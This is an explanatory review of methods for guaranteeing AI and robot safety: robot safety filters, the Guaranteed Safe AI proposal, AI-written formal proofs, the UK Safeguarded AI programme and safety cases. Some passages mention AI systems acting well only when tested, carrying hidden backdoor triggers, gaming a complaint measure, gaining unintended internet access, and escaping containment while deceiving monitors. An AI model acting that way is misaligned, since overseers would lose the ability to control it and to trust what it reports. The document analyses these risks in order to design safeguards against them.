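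The physical results are encouraging but involve few runs. Thirteen runs without harm only show that the rate of harm is below about 21 per cent, even if the runs are a fair sample of later use. The four models with no harmful runs each succeeded at 11 of the 13 tasks. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife, so they avoided harm in these two tasks by leaving them unfinished. In some of these runs the robot lifted its arm and then declined, or put the knife far from the hand.

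A commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, was even more cautious in a separate simulated test. It caused no harm in any of its 39 runs, but only 28 per cent of them were safe successes. Another service, RoboAPI, caused harm in 59 per cent of its runs and had no safe successes. Both ran on adapted versions of the tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

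LEASH addresses hazards that a conventional filter would miss. A filter with a perfect model of the arm can guarantee a collision-free path and still let the robot lower a phone into water, because nobody wrote an equation to forbid it. But GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused some of their harm through badly controlled movements, such as striking the table, and the gates did not prevent all of it. A conventional limit on speed and position would suit those errors better, and a designer can use both methods.

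The gates also benefit from a slow task. When a gate rejects a movement, a robot arm can usually stay still while the model generates another. Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose model as the reviewer, and each check took about 20 seconds, in which time a car at 20 m/s would travel 400 m.

### When the weaker guarantee served better

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Observed outcome |
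|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case action check (Krasowski and colleagues) | Known model and bounded gusts, both correct in the simulator | No violation | Violation rate of 0.00, against about 0.95 for three unprotected agents |
| Predictive control without learning (Yuan and colleagues) | Linear model with the right parameters | Constraints hold if the model is right | Violations when the parameters were wrong |
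| Predictive control with a Gaussian process (Yuan and colleagues) | Rough model and informative data | Constraints hold with a stated probability, under further assumptions | Kept within the constraints in the same test |
| Predictive control with real computing delays (Dao and colleagues) | Each answer arrives on time | None once a deadline passes | Three of four configurations failed with desktop delays |
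| Training with randomised physics (*ControlHarbor*) | The real robot resembles the simulated ones | None | One agent missed the robustness target, another passed a push test |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Well-tested model of the aircraft | Recovery under any pilot, if the model is right | Rescue of an unconscious pilot in 2016 |
| Gates around a general-purpose model (Zhu and colleagues) | The reviewing model judges the scene correctly | None | Less harm for all six models, none on the physical arm for four of five |

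The drone with wrong parameters is the clearest case for a weaker guarantee, because a probabilistic method that learned from data did better than a fixed model. On the tilting-rotor drone, the learned policy had the practical advantage of always producing its output in time. RoboRisk covers hazards for which no strong guarantee was available, because nobody had a formula for them. In each case, the weaker method used information that the stronger one lacked or could not process fast enough.

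Weak methods failed most clearly early in training and in conditions outside their training. They also depended on the quality of the learned part, as the remaining harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 shows. Where a correct model was available, the worst-case check removed the violations and usually also improved the reward.

These experiments are not enough to settle the question for real machines. That would require comparing a strong method that has a slightly wrong model with a weak method that has no model, both well tuned, over thousands of runs on the same hardware. For the stopping car, a designer who has measured the grip to within 10 per cent gives up little by using a worst-case filter, because the margin needed is only about 3 m at 20 m/s. If the grip could be anywhere between 1 and 8 m/s², the filter would start braking 200 m from the line. A learned controller that tests the brakes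 could then be much faster, but only trials on the roads where it will drive could show how often it crashes.

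## Whether general AI systems should be held to strong guarantees

The AI models that controlled robot arms in RoboRisk also write software, answer medical questions and operate computers, and their developers judge their safety mainly by testing them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing is not enough for advanced AI. They want developers to have to show that AI systems above some level of risk or capability meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

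### The three parts of the proposal

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the stopping car, these are the formula for its motion, with a range of values for the grip, the constraint d ≥ 0, and the program that computes the safe set. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to household robots and medical diagnosis, where all three are much harder to write down.

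They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest grade | Some grades in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited. 4: models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
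| Safety specification | 0: none | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI. 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests. 4: an automated search for failures. 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

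On this scale, the LEASH gates have a grade 2 specification, because an AI model interprets their 13 written rules. The proofs for small neural controllers have a grade 3 specification and a grade 9 verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only if it is grade 8 or above. Most useful controllers cannot achieve the top grade of world model, because no controller can handle all possible dynamics.

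The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it. A safety filter works the same way, and its guarantee also depends on the world model.

### What testing can and cannot rule out

Testers can find failures, but they can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. In the extreme case, a model could contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A sufficiently capable AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Random tests are little help against an attacker looking for the one input that works.

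Critics of the proposal answer that people rely on test records for almost every machine they use. No drone comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone, and estimates of how often machines fail come mostly from past results. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that better theory could make tests more informative, for example by explaining how a network's behaviour carries over to new inputs. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering knowledge later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin without proving that a bridge will never fall, so the example supports combining theory with testing more than requiring proofs.

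The case against relying on tests alone is still strong, particularly where attackers are involved. Whether proofs can do better depends on the world model and the specification.

### Building an adequate model of the world

Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the models as programs for experts to audit, or that a learning system could infer many candidate models from data and weight them by how well they fit. Because they don't expect to predict people accurately, they would have the model list everything a person might do and require the guarantee to hold in every case, much as a worst-case controller has to handle every gust within its limits.

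Current science is far from being able to support such guarantees in biology. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to predict what a virus built from it would do inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data on the body's starting state. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain would take about a million times as much. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

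Proponents reply that the physics of everyday conditions is well understood, and that a model can be coarse as long as it includes its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a successful plan needs an accurate prediction of only one course of events, while a safety guarantee has to cover all of them. Similarly, a driver who knows one dry road into town can get there reliably without knowing which other roads are icy.

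Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. They give a simple formula for the cost of an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with any per-step guarantee, small errors add up over a long run. A 99 per cent chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of about one in 100 million per step. To establish that rate by observation, a developer would need about 300 million independent steps without an error. A proof that relies on an uncertain world model is therefore subject to the same limits of testing that it was meant to avoid.

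### Specifying harm

The car's constraint can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparable formula for "never give harmful advice". Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Critics cite misinformation as another hard case, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

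A simpler measure can stand in for harm until a capable system starts optimising against it. For example, a system can meet a limit on user complaints by making it harder to complain. A specification learned from human choices may also be wrong, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss these difficulties and suggest starting with narrow specifications. A DNA synthesiser could provably reject orders for certain pathogens, and AI chips could provably stop working outside a permitted area. Designers can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify its parts. "The car must not hit a pedestrian" is a usable rule even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

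However, a narrow rule protects only against the harms it covers. A synthesiser that refuses every listed sequence may still produce a dangerous one that nobody has listed. The harms that most worry the proposal's supporters, such as people losing control of advanced AI, are among the hardest to specify.

### Proofs at scale

In 2024 the labour of writing proofs was a serious objection to the proposal, because even simple properties of software could take experts years to prove. AI has since removed much of that labour. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense. A small, trustworthy program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model can try again.

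Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the broadest demonstration so far, a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs and watch for crashes. The AI model Claude turned these tests into theorems about every input up to a size limit and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 test entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, and took a few weeks.

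Other projects have gone deeper into a single target:

- Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.
- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model than the one in Anthropic's project but much more widely used.
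- Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of one of the most famous theorems in mathematics. Claude wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, working largely on its own.

None of these proofs is about how a large neural network behaves. Programs and theorems have exact definitions, and the AI proved properties that people could state precisely. Proofs for neural controllers have so far covered only small networks, while a language model has billions of weights and accepts almost any text. One way around this is to replace a network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting a short program from a network that had learned to add numbers, then proving the program correct. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it isn't clear that much of what a language model does could be reduced to readable code.

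### Why cheaper proofs do not improve the model or the specification

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. It can't check whether the premises describe the real machine, or whether the conclusion is what people wanted. Even if proofs became easy to produce, a proof that a car stops in time on roads that allow at least 4 m/s² of braking would not apply on ice, where the car can't brake that hard.

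The software projects have the same limit. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified model of the processor and of Linux, and as EconoTimes notes, they don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proof checker takes as given, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. An error in those lines could make the result meaningless. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions the company had to trust were harder to write than the proofs, because people had to read every line. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise find that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally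 verified systems can still have bugs.

The gap is wider for physical systems. Engineers used formal verification to find design errors in the landing computer of the Mars rover Perseverance, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. A correct proof about a machine is also useful only if it applies to the machine in use, and someone using a chatbot over the internet has no direct way to check which system is answering. Proponents want to solve this problem with tamper-detecting hardware, which would first have to be built and inspected.

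### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the proposal into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. It included a shared language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs, as well as a dedicated machine-learning team. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for the team.

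ARIA never appointed that team. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear soon in leading AI models anyway. It put more effort into the shared tools instead. In 2026, Nora Ammann took over as director, and ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. Its list of targets includes software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

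Software and chips are sensible places to start, because people designed them and can describe them far more exactly than a human body or a society. For the same reason, success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can build the broader world models in the 2024 proposal.

### Keeping the guarded system useful

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that guaranteed systems could remain competitive, but a guarantee can make a system too conservative. If the world model places no limits on what people might do with a chatbot's answers, it may be possible to certify the chatbot as harmless only if it never answers. Stronger assumptions about people would allow more answers, but the guarantee would then fail if people behaved differently.

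Dalrymple and colleagues propose a compromise for self-driving cars, in which the car meets a full specification in situations its designers have modelled and a smaller set of core rules elsewhere. Monitors check whether the designers' assumptions still hold and switch to a backup when they don't. This would preserve much of the car's usefulness, provided the monitors detect the change early enough. They would be too late if the car met a sheet of ice just before a wall.

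*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of general AI, and that developers who built verified software instead of general AI would lose out to competitors. *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as the law already bans the sale of drugs without them. Such a ban would remove the competitive disadvantage only among developers subject to the same law. The comparison with drugs also supports a weaker standard than proof, because regulators approve drugs mainly on statistical evidence from clinical trials.

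### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, such as proofs, test results or operating procedures. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, but they want them to provide quantitative guarantees, so the disagreement is over how strong the evidence has to be.

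OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should need structured safety documentation to continue. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection. Models train without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

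Developers can use this approach now, for systems that nobody can model completely, and revise the argument after an incident. They can also use it to support a useful claim without predicting everything an AI might do. For example, if a model can't reach the outside world during training, many kinds of harm are impossible at that stage, whatever the model does.

The protection added by several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose containment fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 100,000. If the abilities that let a model escape also let it deceive the monitor, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The 35-second stop prevents harm only if nothing irreversible can happen in those 35 seconds.

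A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model could similarly assume the model is safe because it has a long record of clean tests.

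Formal proofs can strengthen some parts of a safety case. The software that confines a model during training is ordinary code, so an AI-written proof could show that the software has no flaw of a specified kind. The proof would not cover the risk that a person reads the model's output and acts on it.
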